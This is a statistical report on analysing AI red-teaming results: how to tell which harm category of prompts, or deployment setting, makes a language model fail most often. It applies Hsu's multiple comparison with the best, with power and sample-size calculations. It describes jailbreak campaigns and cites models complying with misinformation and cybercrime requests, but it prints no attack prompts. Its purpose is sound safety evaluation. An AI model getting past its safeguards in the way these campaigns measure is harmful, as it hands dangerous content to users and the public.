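# Finding the most failure-prone prompt category in AI red-teaming with Hsu's multiple comparison with the best

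## Why the category with the highest observed failure rate may not be the worst

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". To test a language model, people or other models write prompts meant to draw out something it should refuse to produce, such as instructions for a crime. Developers use the results to decide what to fix, and they also cite them in public. For example, OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) compares the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol partly on requests from human red-teamers.

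Testers usually sort their prompts into categories, most often by the kind of harm at stake. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used eleven categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and intellectual property, with 24 basic prompts in each. A jailbreak is a prompt crafted to get round a model's safeguards. A category can also be a deployment setting. The same model may answer questions in a chat window, sort someone's email or operate a computer, and it may be easier to attack in some settings than in others. Either way, readers of the results want to know in which category the model fails most often.

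### From verdicts to a failure rate

A judge (a person or another model) reads the output for each prompt and labels it harmful or not harmful. A category's observed failure rate is the share of its judged outputs labeled harmful, so 8 harmful outputs from 50 prompts give a rate of 16%. Most of the literature calls this the attack success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found this measure in 66 of them. They also found that judges can disagree about the same output.

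A category's observed failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each prompt allows. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that many studies count an attack as successful if any one of several responses is harmful. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time, even though the model is no weaker. Failure rates are comparable across categories only when each prompt gets the same number of attempts.

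The quantity that matters is a category's true failure rate p, the probability that a prompt drawn from the category leads the model to a harmful output. We can't observe p directly, and it may differ from the observed rate. Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues stress this distinction in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). If one attack succeeded in 65% of trials and another in 40%, those figures describe only those trials. Concluding that the first attack is better in general is an inference that needs an argument. The same applies when comparing two categories of prompts.

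Current tools make it very easy to describe observed failure rates by category. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents a system from the company Dreadnode in which an operator states a goal in plain language and an AI agent plans the attacks, runs them and writes up the findings. One of its dashboards is a colour-coded grid of success rates by harm category and type of attack, meant to reveal "which harm categories the model is most vulnerable to". The paper's description of the grid mentions no margin of error. In a trial on Meta's model Llama Scout, the agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours. The accompanying public dataset holds 80 attack goals in 12 harm categories, an average of fewer than seven distinct goals per category. The trial's overall success rate is also unclear. The headline figure is 85%, but the outcome counts list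 401 full jailbreaks among the 674 attacks, or 59.5%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### Ten equal categories

Suppose a campaign has ten categories with 50 prompts in each, and the model's true failure rate is exactly 10% in all ten, so no category is the worst. The observed rates will still differ by chance, with perhaps three failures in one category and eight in another. If the prompts are independent, the binomial distribution gives the size of this effect (own calculation). The highest of the ten observed rates averages 16.9% and the lowest averages 4.0%, a fourfold difference due entirely to chance. The highest observed rate is at least 16% in 73% of such campaigns, and at least 20%, double the true rate, in 22% of them.

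The standard error measures this kind of noise. It is the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one over many repetitions of the same test, and for n independent prompts it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 10% and n = 50, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points. The observed rate of a category chosen beforehand will be within two standard errors of its true rate about 95% of the time. The category in the top row was selected because its observed rate was the highest, so that rate tends to overestimate the true one. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the mean. Here that gives an expected highest observed rate of 16.5%, close to the exact figure.

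A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, covers the true value 95% of the time. Wan and colleagues use one such method, the Wilson interval, for their own success rates. For 8 failures in 50, it runs from about 8% to 28%, which includes the true 10%. For 10 failures in 50, it runs from about 11% to 33%, which excludes it. A given category will have ten or more failures only about 2.5% of the time, but the top category of the ten will have that many in 22% of campaigns. Printing an interval beside each row is an improvement, but it does not correct for how the top row was selected, because the 95% coverage applies to a category fixed in advance rather than one picked for its high failure rate.

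An analyst has to keep the familywise error rate small, which is the probability of making at least one false statement in a set of comparisons. If ten independent intervals each have a 5% chance of missing the true value, the chance that at least one misses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. The risk is higher when the categories are compared with each other, since ten categories make 45 pairs. If all ten are equal and an analyst tests every pair at the 5% level, at least one "significant" difference will turn up in about 63% of campaigns (own calculation, with a normal approximation). The crudest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the statements. Each of the ten intervals then needs 99.5% confidence, which makes it about 40% wider.

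Suppose the developers retrain the model against the top category, which had an observed failure rate of 17%, and test it again with 50 fresh prompts. Even if the retraining did nothing, the new rate will average 10%, the category's true failure rate, and the team will report the drop as a success.

### How large a lead is large enough

The top category's lead over the runner-up has to be compared with the lead that chance alone would produce. Even among ten equally failure-prone categories with 50 prompts each, the highest observed failure rate exceeds the second highest by about two percentage points on average. Real categories are rarely all equal, and the example does not show that published rankings are wrong.

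In the MLCommons results, intellectual property has the highest failure rate under attack, 22.66%, followed by hate at 21.79%. Maple and colleagues report these rates without confidence intervals. If all 24 prompts in each category were tested with all eleven attacks on all eight models, and the resulting 2,112 outputs per category were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points, which is larger than the 0.9-point lead (own calculation). Outputs from the same prompt tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably much larger. Maple and colleagues also caution that the prompts are not a random sample of each hazard. More repetitions would not fix this, because they would only make the estimates for those 24 prompts more precise.

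*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) tests the model Mistral-Large in three configurations on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, using six categories of 22 to 67 requests each. Misinformation has the highest compliance rate in all three configurations. In the "Helpful" configuration, the model complied with 72.3% of misinformation requests and 43.3% of requests in the runner-up category, cybercrime. That lead is about 3.5 standard errors, too large to attribute plausibly to chance. In the "SA" configuration, the rates for the same two categories are 44.6% and 35.8%, a lead of about one standard error, which could easily arise by chance. A ranking puts misinformation first in both cases and doesn't show this difference. The standard errors are this report's own calculations and treat requests as independent. The paper's significance tests compare configurations within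 each category, not categories with each other, and according to a note in the paper they are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

Some papers defend their choice of top category statistically, but they compare it with the lowest category rather than the second highest. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) has fourteen categories of five questions each. Its highest category, government decisions, averages 60.9% with an interval from 51.3% to 70.5%, and its lowest, health consultation, averages 17.5% with an interval from 8.6% to 26.4%. The paper cites the lack of overlap between these intervals as support for its choice of the most vulnerable category. This is good evidence that the fourteen categories are not all alike, but it cannot show whether the highest is worse than the second highest.

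Unequal category sizes make the problem worse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, ranks the "most broken" harm categories but notes that one category has 103 test behaviours and another has only one. The standard error of an observed failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the rates of small categories vary most by chance. Small categories therefore tend to land at the top or bottom of a ranking, whatever their true rates are.

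### Picking, naming and a candidate set

"Which category is the worst?" can be a request for three different things, and they differ a great deal in what they cost.

*Picking* means reporting the category with the highest observed failure rate. It suits decisions that have to be made anyway, such as where to spend the next month's repair effort. The statistician Robert Bechhofer formalized the problem in 1954, beginning the tradition called ranking and selection. *Where Does the Union Bound Go?* (2026) discusses this tradition alongside later related methods. The planner chooses the smallest gap that matters between the true failure rates of the worst category and the next worst, then collects enough data to pick the worst category with, say, 90% probability whenever the true gap is at least that large. If the gap is smaller, the guarantee no longer holds, but a category picked by mistake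 may be nearly as bad as the worst one, so work on it is hardly wasted. Picking still needs more data than one might expect. If one category truly fails at 20% and nine others at 10%, with 50 independent prompts in each, the worst category has the highest observed rate, without a tie, in only 64% of campaigns (own calculation).

*Naming* a category means stating, from the data and at a set error rate, that it is the worst. A safety report that calls one category the worst is naming it, and readers who never see the data will rely on that claim. A method for naming must therefore be able to name nothing. With the ten equal categories, it should decline to name one at least 95% of the time, whereas picking always produces an answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a laboratory can often calculate before a test which claims its result could support.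 Kaur's conditions include enough data, test prompts that represent what the model will receive in use, and good behaviour that carries over to prompts outside the set. Controlling the error rate addresses only the first of these.

A *candidate set* is the list of categories that the data have not ruled out as the worst. The team can stop testing the categories that have been ruled out and use those prompts on the ones that remain. With ten categories that have equal failure rates, most or all should stay on the list, which reflects how little the campaign has found out. If only one category remains, the team can name it as the worst.

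Jason Hsu's multiple comparison with the best (MCB), published in 1984, produces such a set by comparing each group with the best of the others. In red-teaming, the "best" group is the one with the highest failure rate. Researchers in other fields use MCB this way. *Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* (2025), for example, applies it to find which subgroups of people may have the largest influence on their contacts. Searches of the preprint literature found no red-team study that uses MCB, so the calculations in the later sections illustrate how to apply the procedure rather than report existing practice.

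The closest analysis is in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), which tested twenty models in ten safety domains and compared the domains with Tukey's method, controlling the familywise error rate over all 45 pairs. Privacy and impersonation came out worst, with only 24.3% of responses safe on average, followed by unqualified professional advice, with 53.8%. The text states that the privacy domain was significantly worse than all but two of the others, but the full table of comparisons shows it significantly worse than all nine. In the table, its safe-response rate is 29 points below that of the next worst domain, with an interval from 13 to 46 points. The table's figures therefore identify privacy as the worst domain. However, the analysis uses the twenty models' average scores on a fixed list of some twenty prompts per domain, so the result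 concerns models in general on those prompts. It doesn't show which domain is worst for any one model, or how another list of prompts would have ranked the domains. Tukey's method also widens the intervals to cover comparisons that aren't needed here, such as the one between hate speech and misinformation, two of the safest domains, whereas MCB leaves those comparisons out.

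## Hsu's multiple comparison with the best, step by step

MCB gives each category a confidence interval for the difference between its true failure rate and the highest true rate among the other categories. An analyst can use the two ends of that interval to decide whether to name the category as the worst, rule it out or keep it as a candidate. Hsu's papers compare means, and a failure rate is the mean of outcomes coded 1 for harmful and 0 for not harmful.

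### Origins

MCB grew out of work from the 1950s on choosing among several groups. Experimenters at the time usually tested whether all the group means were equal. Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, instead ranked the means and worked out the sample sizes needed to choose among the groups.

Shanti Gupta's subset selection, published in 1956 and 1965, works with whatever sample size the experimenter has. It returns a set of candidate groups that contains the best one with a fixed minimum probability, whatever the true means are. *Some Results in the Theory of Subset Selection Procedures* contrasts this with Bechhofer's approach, which is mainly about designing the experiment, whereas the size of Gupta's subset depends on the results.

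In an example from *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*, Dunnett (1955) compared three chemical treatments of fabric with the standard process. The first treatment raised the mean breaking strength by 11 pounds. Dunnett subtracted an allowance of 9 pounds and concluded that the true gain was at least 2 pounds. The allowance is just large enough for all three such conclusions to be correct in 95% of experiments. An earlier method wrongly treated the three comparisons as independent, even though they share the same control.

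Hsu's problem resembles Dunnett's, except that the control is the best group, and nobody knows which group that is. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for all Distances from the "Best"* (Hsu, 1981) gives upper limits on how far each group falls short of the best. *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best* (Hsu, 1984) adds lower limits and compares each group with the best of the others. The upper limits reproduce Gupta's subset and the lower limits reproduce Bechhofer's guarantee, both at the same confidence level. An analyst can therefore pick a category and report a candidate set from the same data without splitting the allowed error rate between them.

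The change of reference group also made the results easier to read. In *Partitioning for Confidence Sets, Confident Directions, and Decision Paths*, a chapter that Hsu co-wrote, Finner, Tang and colleagues (2020) point out that a group's distance from the overall best can never be negative. Its difference from the best of the other groups is positive if it is the best and negative if it is not, so the analyst only has to check where the interval lies relative to zero.

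### The intervals

Suppose each of k categories has n prompts, and write p̂ᵢ for the observed failure rate of category i. The first quantity to compute is

Dᵢ = p̂ᵢ − (the highest observed rate among the other categories).

For the top category, Dᵢ is its lead over the runner-up. For any other category, Dᵢ is negative and shows how far it trails the top one. The second quantity is the margin

W = d·σ·√(2/n).

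Here σ is the standard deviation of a single outcome, so σ√(2/n) is the standard error of the difference between two observed rates. The critical value d depends on the number of categories and the permitted error rate. The standard form of MCB assumes that σ is the same in every category. This is only approximately true for yes-or-no outcomes, because their variance, p(1 − p), depends on the category's failure rate p. The analyst therefore uses the average of the categories' variances for σ².

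The interval for category i then runs

from min(0, Dᵢ − W) to max(0, Dᵢ + W).

Apart from the zeros, this is the familiar "estimate plus or minus a margin". The min and max extend the interval to zero whenever it would otherwise miss it, which is why Hsu calls the intervals constrained. The analyst reads them as follows:

- If the lower end is 0, the category's true failure rate is at least as high as all the others, and the analyst can name it as the worst. This happens when it leads the runner-up by W or more.
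- If the upper end is 0, some other category has a true rate at least as high, and the analyst can rule this one out. This happens when it trails the top category by W or more.
- If neither end is 0, the category stays in the candidate set.

When one category leads by at least W, every other category trails it by at least W, so naming it the worst always rules out the rest. Because of the constraint, a named category's interval starts at zero, so MCB can show that the category is the worst but not give a positive minimum for its lead.

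### Four categories with 200 prompts each

In this example, four categories, A to D, have 200 independent prompts each and 62, 44, 30 and 24 failures. The variances p̂(1 − p̂) are 0.214, 0.172, 0.128 and 0.106. Their average is 0.155, so σ is 0.393. The factor √(2/200) is 0.1, so the standard error of a difference is 3.9 percentage points. For four categories and a 5% error rate, d is 2.062, so W is about 0.081, or 8.1 points.

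| Category | Failures | Observed rate | Dᵢ (points) | Interval (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 31% | +9 | 0 to 17.1 | named |
| B | 44 | 22% | −9 | −17.1 to 0 | ruled out |
| C | 30 | 15% | −16 | −24.1 to 0 | ruled out |
| D | 24 | 12% | −19 | −27.1 to 0 | ruled out |

A's lead of 9 points exceeds the margin, so the team can name A as the worst category.

Now suppose B had 50 failures instead of 44. Its observed rate is 25%, A's lead shrinks to 6 points, and the margin rises slightly to 8.2. A's interval becomes −2.2 to 14.2 and B's becomes −14.2 to 2.2. C and D still trail by far more than the margin, so MCB rules them out and leaves A and B as candidates. The lower end of A's interval means that even if A is not the worst category, its true failure rate is at most 2.2 points below the worst one's, so a team loses little by picking it.

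The first result is not robust. With 46 failures in B rather than 44, A's lead would be 8.0 points, just short of the margin. The result also depends on the choice of σ. A and B have higher variances than C and D, so using only the variances of A and B would raise the margin to 9.05 points, and A would not be named the most failure-prone category. For yes-or-no data, a result this close to the margin calls for a method that does not rely on the normal approximation, such as Wilcox's test, described in a later section.

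### Why all the intervals hold at once

The 95% guarantee applies to the whole set of intervals, and its proof needs only one event. Let w be the worst category, or any one of them if several are tied. Let eᵢ = p̂ᵢ − pᵢ be the chance error in category i's observed rate. The event E is that, for every other category j,

eⱼ − e_w < W.

E means that chance does not raise any other category by W or more relative to the worst one. The proof shows that whenever E occurs, all k intervals contain the true differences they estimate.

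**The upper end for w.** Rearranging the inequality gives p_w − pⱼ < p̂_w − p̂ⱼ + W for every j. The smallest value of the left side over all j is w's true lead over the next category, and the smallest value of the right side is D_w + W, so the true lead is below D_w + W.

**The lower end for any other category i.** The highest true rate among the categories other than i is p_w, so the interval must cover pᵢ − p_w. By E, this difference is greater than p̂ᵢ − p̂_w − W. Since p̂_w cannot exceed the highest observed rate among the categories other than i, p̂ᵢ − p̂_w − W is at least Dᵢ − W. The lower end is therefore below the true difference.

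The remaining ends of the intervals cannot be wrong, whatever the data. The lower end for w is never above zero, so it cannot exceed the true difference, which is zero or positive. For any other category, the true difference is zero or negative, so it cannot exceed the upper end, which is never below zero.

A one-sided critical value is enough, even though each interval has two ends, because all the inequalities in E limit error in the same direction. Each one limits how much worse a category can look, relative to w, than it really is. The opposite error, in which w looks too far ahead, moves some ends of the intervals further from zero but never makes an interval exclude the true value.

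Finner and colleagues reach the same result by testing k hypotheses, each stating that a particular category is the worst. If there are no ties, exactly one of them is true, so the analyst can wrongly reject at most one and needs no correction across the k tests. Each test compares its category with the k − 1 others in one direction only and corrects for just those comparisons. With ten categories, each test therefore corrects for nine one-sided comparisons instead of the 45 two-sided comparisons among all pairs.

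### The critical value d

The analyst chooses d so that E has probability 1 − α, where α is the permitted error rate. For large samples, the k − 1 differences in E are approximately normal, and each pair of them has a correlation of one half because they all share the error e_w. The value of d solves

∫ Φ(z + √2·d)^(k−1) φ(z) dz = 1 − α,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The variable z stands for the chance error in the worst category, measured in standard errors, and the power k − 1 appears because every other category has to stay below the margin.

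| Categories (k) | Comparisons in E | d at 5% | d at 10% | Tukey's constant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2.062 | 1.734 | 2.57 |
| 7 | 6 | 2.292 | 1.978 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.417 | 2.109 | 3.16 |

The 5% values of d (2.06, 2.29 and 2.42) match, to two decimals, those that Dunnett printed in 1955 for comparisons with a known control. Dunnett took them from Bechhofer's tables, since both problems lead to the same distribution. With two categories, d is the ordinary one-sided value of 1.645. It then grows slowly, by 17% between four categories and ten. For ten categories, d would be 2.53 if the nine comparisons were independent, but their correlation lowers it to 2.42.

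This gives a quick check on published results. For six categories, Dunnett's value is 2.23. In the tests of Mistral-Large described earlier, misinformation led the runner-up by 3.5 standard errors in one configuration, which is enough to name it the worst of the six categories, but by only about one in another, which is not enough. The check is rough because the standard form of MCB assumes categories of equal size, and these differ.

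When sample sizes differ, each pair of categories has its own standard error, and d also depends on which category is treated as the control. The statistics program JMP therefore computes a separate critical value for each group. As JMP's *With Best, Hsu MCB* (2020) explains, its p-values come from one-sided Dunnett tests, and the groups it rules out are those outside Gupta's subset. Dunnett found that an experimenter with a known control should give it more observations than each treatment, by a factor of about the square root of the number of treatments. A red team can't do this at the start because it doesn't know which category is the worst.

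The values in the table also assume that errors in different categories are independent. This assumption fails if, for example, a team tries the same requests in a chat window and in an email assistant, since a request that succeeds in one is more likely to succeed in the other. Horrace and Schmidt (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons with the Best, with Economic Applications*, show that the table's values still hold if the correlation is the same for every pair of categories and the analyst uses the correct standard error of a difference. Unequal correlations can change the result, as they did when Horrace and Schmidt compared the efficiency of ten Texas electric utilities over 18 years. With the standard critical value, only one firm remained a candidate for the best. But the correlations between the estimated differences averaged 0.86 instead of the assumed 0.5, and a version of MCB that allowed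 for this left two candidates.

### What the error rate covers

At the 5% level, all the statements in an MCB analysis are true together in at least 95% of campaigns. If the team names a category, it is claiming that the category's true failure rate is *at least as high as* every other category's. Suppose A and B both fail at exactly 30% and the other categories at 10%. Naming A is then correct, and so is ruling out B, because that only means some other category is at least as bad. MCB does not count choosing one tied category over another as an error.

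This is harmless for a team deciding what to repair, since A is as good a place to start as B. But a reader might take "A is the worst category" to mean that B is safer, and MCB doesn't guarantee that. Even if we count naming A in a tie as an error, such errors would be rare with four or more categories. The risk is highest when two categories are tied and the rest fail far less often. The chance of naming either of the two is then about 3.9% with four categories and 1.6% with ten (own calculation, normal approximation). With only two categories in total, it is 10%.

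The familywise error rate covers the error of naming a category as the worst when another has a strictly higher true rate. The probability of this error is at most about 2% with four categories and 0.8% with ten (own calculation, same approximation). Most of the permitted 5% therefore allows for a different error, ruling out the worst category.

Exact ties are probably uncommon. Finner and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey's view that the long-run values of any two treatments differ at some decimal place. Near-ties are more realistic, and MCB handles them by naming no category. In the earlier example, ten categories each fail at 10%, with 50 prompts per category. The margin is about 14.5 points, but the top category leads the second by only two points on average, so MCB names a category in well under 1% of such campaigns. It rules out any given category about 5% of the time, so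 on average 9.5 of the ten stay in the candidate set (own calculations).

### Comparison with all-pairs methods

Recent tools for comparing language models usually test every pair. The statistical problem is the same as a red team's, with models in place of categories. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends a single test of whether any of the models differ, followed by Tukey's method if every model answers the same questions and the questions are unrelated. For other designs, it recommends Tukey's method as an approximation, or Holm's or Bonferroni's for a firm guarantee.

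Tukey's method covers every pair of categories, so it needs a larger constant than MCB (3.16 rather than 2.42 for ten categories). The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so Tukey's method needs (3.16/2.42)² ≈ 1.7 times as many prompts to reach the same margin.

In the four-category example, whether A's lead over B is significant depends on the method. Tukey's margin is 2.57 × 3.9, or about 10.1 points, so the 9-point lead is not significant. It is not significant under Holm's method either. That method sorts the p-values of the six pairs and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. The differences between A and D, A and C, and B and D all pass. The difference between A and B comes fourth, and its p-value of 0.022 is above the threshold of 0.05/3, or about 0.017.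 Holm's method does establish that B is worse than D, but this is of little use to a team looking for the worst category.

MCB has a similar but smaller advantage in a published model comparison. Mandujano Reyes scored six small language models on 1,497 questions and found a standard error of about 1.28 points for the difference between two models. The models' accuracies were 29.1%, 27.8%, 27.1%, 25.5%, 25.3% and 23.8%. If that standard error holds for every pair, MCB's margin is about 2.9 points, which leaves three candidates for the best model. The Bonferroni margin for 15 pairs is about 3.8 points, which adds the model at 25.5% as a fourth candidate (own calculation).

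The advantage does not always change the conclusion. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that applies Holm's method to all pairs, and uses it to reanalyze the published scores of nine older language models on 14,042 exam questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o at the top. With nine models, MCB requires a lead of nearly 0.9 points if the two scores are independent, so it would not identify a single best model either (own calculation).

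All-pairs methods are the right choice for ranking all the categories, because MCB cannot be used to determine whether C is worse than D. MCB does not require a preliminary test for overall differences, since its error rate already covers the case where all categories are equal.

### The two-sided version

Horrace and Schmidt use an earlier form of MCB, which gives both lower and upper limits on how far each group falls below the best. They wanted a minimum as well as a maximum for each firm's inefficiency, and the constrained intervals don't provide a minimum. In red-teaming, the two-sided version can show that a category's failure rate is at least some number of points below the worst category's, whereas the constrained version can only rule the category out as the worst.

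The construction starts from ordinary two-sided comparisons with a control, using the unknown best group as the control. Any of the candidates could be the best, so each interval has to allow for all of them, which widens it by the spread of their observed values. Horrace and Schmidt report early simulations with realistic settings in which a nominal 90% statement often held more than 99% of the time. The intervals were much wider than necessary, especially when the data left many candidates.

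That finding does not apply to Hsu's constrained intervals. When the worst category has a much higher failure rate than the rest, the intervals are all correct exactly when E occurs, so their joint coverage equals the stated level. The same is true in the limit when all the categories have almost, but not exactly, equal failure rates (own derivation, normal approximation). In both cases, a smaller d would reduce the joint coverage below the stated level.

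The two-sided version also needs a larger critical value, 2.35 instead of 2.06 for four categories. In the first version of the example, this raises the margin from 8.1 to 9.2 points, so A's 9-point lead is no longer enough to name it the most failure-prone category.

Even a large dataset can leave many candidates. Horrace and Schmidt report an analysis of 53,669 people that compared wage gaps between men and women in 14 industries. Six industries remained candidates for the smallest gap at the 95% level. Among 171 Indonesian rice farms observed over six growing seasons, 92 remained candidates for the most efficient, even at the 90% level.

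## A planned campaign with ten categories: power and sample size

Before a campaign starts, the team has to decide how many prompts to write for each category. That number depends on the smallest gap Δ worth detecting, the permitted error rate, and the power, which is the probability that the campaign succeeds when the gap is that large. The example uses ten categories, a Δ of 10 percentage points, a 5% error rate and 90% power.

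Figures without a named source were calculated for this report. The calculations assume that every category gets the same number of prompts, that prompts are independent and get one attempt each, that the judge makes no mistakes, and that observed failure rates are approximately normal. Unless other failure rates are given, they use σ² = 0.25, the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, which occurs at a failure rate of 50%.

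### Why the power of an overall test misleads

Textbook power calculations for several groups usually concern an overall test of only whether all the groups are equal, which for failure rates is normally a chi-squared test. If one category fails 10 percentage points more often than nine equal others, this test needs about 550 prompts per category to reach 90% power. With the same 550 prompts per category, MCB identifies the worst category in only 43% of campaigns. In roughly half of all campaigns, then, the team would learn that the categories differ but not which one is worst.

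Ohio State University's *Sample size computation for multiple comparisons*, a guide to Hsu's approach, raises the more basic objection that an overall test can reject equality for the wrong reason. It may reject because group 2's sample mean is much higher than group 3's, even though group 2's true mean is lower. That rejection still counts as a success in the power calculation, but a team that acted on it would repair the wrong category.

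*Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* compares the two kinds of power in a simulation with four subgroups whose true effects were 1, 2, 3 and 4. The overall test had a power of 1.000 and MCB a power of 0.844. MCB's lower power is expected, but the size of the difference is hard to explain. The reported standard error of each effect was 0.052, so even neighbouring subgroups were more than 13 standard errors apart, and MCB should have separated them almost every time.

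### Correct and useful inference

Hsu (1988), in *Sample size computation for designing multiple comparison experiments*, took up the planning problem for multiple comparisons. The approach replaces the power of an overall test with the joint probability of two events, which Ohio State University defines as follows:

- The inference is *correct* if every separation the analysis makes is in the right direction.
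- The inference is *useful* if the analysis separates all groups that are sufficiently far apart.

Neither is enough alone. An analysis that never separates anything is always correct, and one that separates everything is always useful.

Computing the joint probability exactly takes a double integral, because the analyst has to estimate σ from the same data. Olivier Guilbaud proposed two shortcuts in 1997. Suppose the inference is correct with probability 95% and useful with probability 90%. The first shortcut assumes that the two kinds of failure never happen together, which gives 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.850. The true value can't be lower than this. The second assumes that the two events are independent, which gives 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. This is slightly too high, because a large estimate of σ widens the intervals, which makes them more likely to be correct but less likely to be useful. The true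 value lies between the two results, which differ by only half a percentage point, so either is accurate enough for planning.

If two categories tie for the highest failure rate, no amount of data can show that one is worse than the other. *Identifying Key Influencers* therefore extends Hsu's definition so that an analysis succeeds when it rules out every inferior group and keeps all those tied for best. A red team could adopt the same rule if its campaign aims for a short candidate set.

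### Prompts needed for picking

Picking succeeds when the worst category, w, has the highest observed rate. For every other category j, chance must not close the true gap:

eⱼ − e_w < p_w − pⱼ.

If every other category lies exactly Δ below the worst, the right side is Δ each time. This is the same event that the proof of MCB relies on, with Δ in place of the margin W. It has probability 1 − α when Δ equals d_α standard errors of a difference, that is, when Δ = d_α·σ·√(2/n). Solving for n gives

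n = 2σ²d_α²/Δ².

This is the sample size for Bechhofer's selection problem. Milton and Rizvi note that the guaranteed probability must be above 1/k, since choosing at random already succeeds that often.

For ten categories and a 5% error rate, d_α is 2.417. The formula gives 2 × 0.25 × 2.417²/0.10², which rounds up to 293 prompts per category, or 2,930 in all. Accepting a 10% chance of picking the wrong category lowers the requirement to 223 prompts per category.

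A planner without a table of d can use the Bonferroni value for nine one-sided comparisons, 2.54, which raises the required sample size from 293 to 323. *Selection Sample Size Approximations* (Ramberg, 1972) gives two other conservative approximations.

### Prompts needed for naming

To be named, the worst category must lead every other category by at least the margin W. With a true gap of Δ, this requires

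eⱼ − e_w ≤ Δ − W for every other category j.

The probability of this is 1 − β when Δ − W equals d_β standard errors, where d_β is the critical value for an error rate of β instead of α. Since W is itself d_α standard errors, Δ must equal d_α + d_β standard errors, and

n = 2σ²(d_α + d_β)²/Δ².

At β = 10%, d_β is 2.109, so the ten-category campaign needs 1,025 prompts per category, or 10,250 in all. Naming therefore takes three and a half times as many prompts as picking.

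A team that chooses its sample size for picking the worst category should not expect to be able to name it. With 293 prompts per category, the margin W equals the worst category's true lead Δ, so its observed lead exceeds W only if chance favors it in all nine comparisons. The probability of that is 1 in 10, the same as the probability that a particular one of ten identical categories comes out on top. The campaign would pick the right category 95% of the time but name it only 10% of the time.

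Some definitions of power do not account for this difference. Hsu's own program for all-pairs comparisons, Ohio State University's *pmca.f* (1997), takes the number of groups, the confidence level, the sample size and the gap divided by σ. It calculates how often the intervals are correct and have a margin no larger than that gap. *Identifying Key Influencers* uses the same condition on the margin in its power formula for MCB. But even when an interval is correct, the estimated difference can be nearly W below the true one, so correct intervals are certain to show a separation only if the true gap is at least 2W. To separate categories 10 points apart, a user of the program would therefore enter a gap of 5 points, divided by σ.

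For MCB, the stricter condition W = Δ/2 requires 1,169 prompts per category, four times as many as picking does. The naming formula gives the same number when β is also 5%.

The 90% in the naming formula doesn't need to be reduced further to allow for incorrect inference. When all the other categories lie Δ below the worst and β is larger than α, any chance error small enough for MCB to name the worst category is also small enough for all its intervals to be correct. The probability of both is then 90%. Guilbaud's first shortcut would give 85%, which would lead a planner to aim for 95% usefulness and write 144 unnecessary prompts per category.

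Verheijen (1996) proposes a similarly structured rule in another branch of the field, objecting that Bechhofer's method selects the top group even when its lead is tiny. Verheijen's method selects a single group only if it leads the second by at least c. Otherwise, it keeps every group within c of the top. The planner chooses c and the sample size together.

### Why equal gaps are the hardest case

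Both formulas assume that the nine other categories all lie exactly Δ below the worst. If one of them lies further below, the condition on its chance error becomes easier to meet and the other eight conditions do not change, so the probability of success can only rise. A sample size that works for equal gaps therefore works whenever the runner-up is at least Δ below the worst. This argument treats the variance as fixed, which is safe when the plan uses the largest possible variance.

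Real campaigns will usually need fewer prompts. Suppose one rival is 10 points behind the worst category and the other eight are so far behind that they hardly matter. Only one comparison is then in doubt, and about 685 prompts per category are enough for 90% power, a third fewer than 1,025. The margin still has to allow for ten categories, because the team doesn't know in advance which ones are close. The lower figure is suitable for planning only if the team has good evidence that most categories are far behind.

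If the true gap is 5 points instead of 10, Hsu's method will identify the worst category in only 7% of campaigns with 1,025 prompts per category, although that category will have the highest observed failure rate in 93% of them. Restoring 90% power would take four times as many prompts, about 41,000 in all, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. Δ therefore affects the budget more than any other choice in the plan, and a team should base it on the difference that would change its decisions.

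### Failure rates below 50%

Few models fail on half of all adversarial prompts. For other rates, the planner replaces 2σ² with the sum of the variances of the two categories that matter most,

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂),

where p₁ is the worst category's failure rate and p₂ = p₁ − Δ is the runner-up's. If the worst category fails at 15% and the others at 5%, the sum is 0.175 instead of 0.5, and naming takes about 360 prompts per category instead of 1,025.

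A second version uses the arcsine transformation. The quantity 2·arcsin(√p̂), in radians, has a variance of about 1/n whatever the true failure rate is, so the formula no longer contains a variance. The gap on the new scale is

h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂),

and the sample size for naming is

n = 2(d_α + d_β)²/h².

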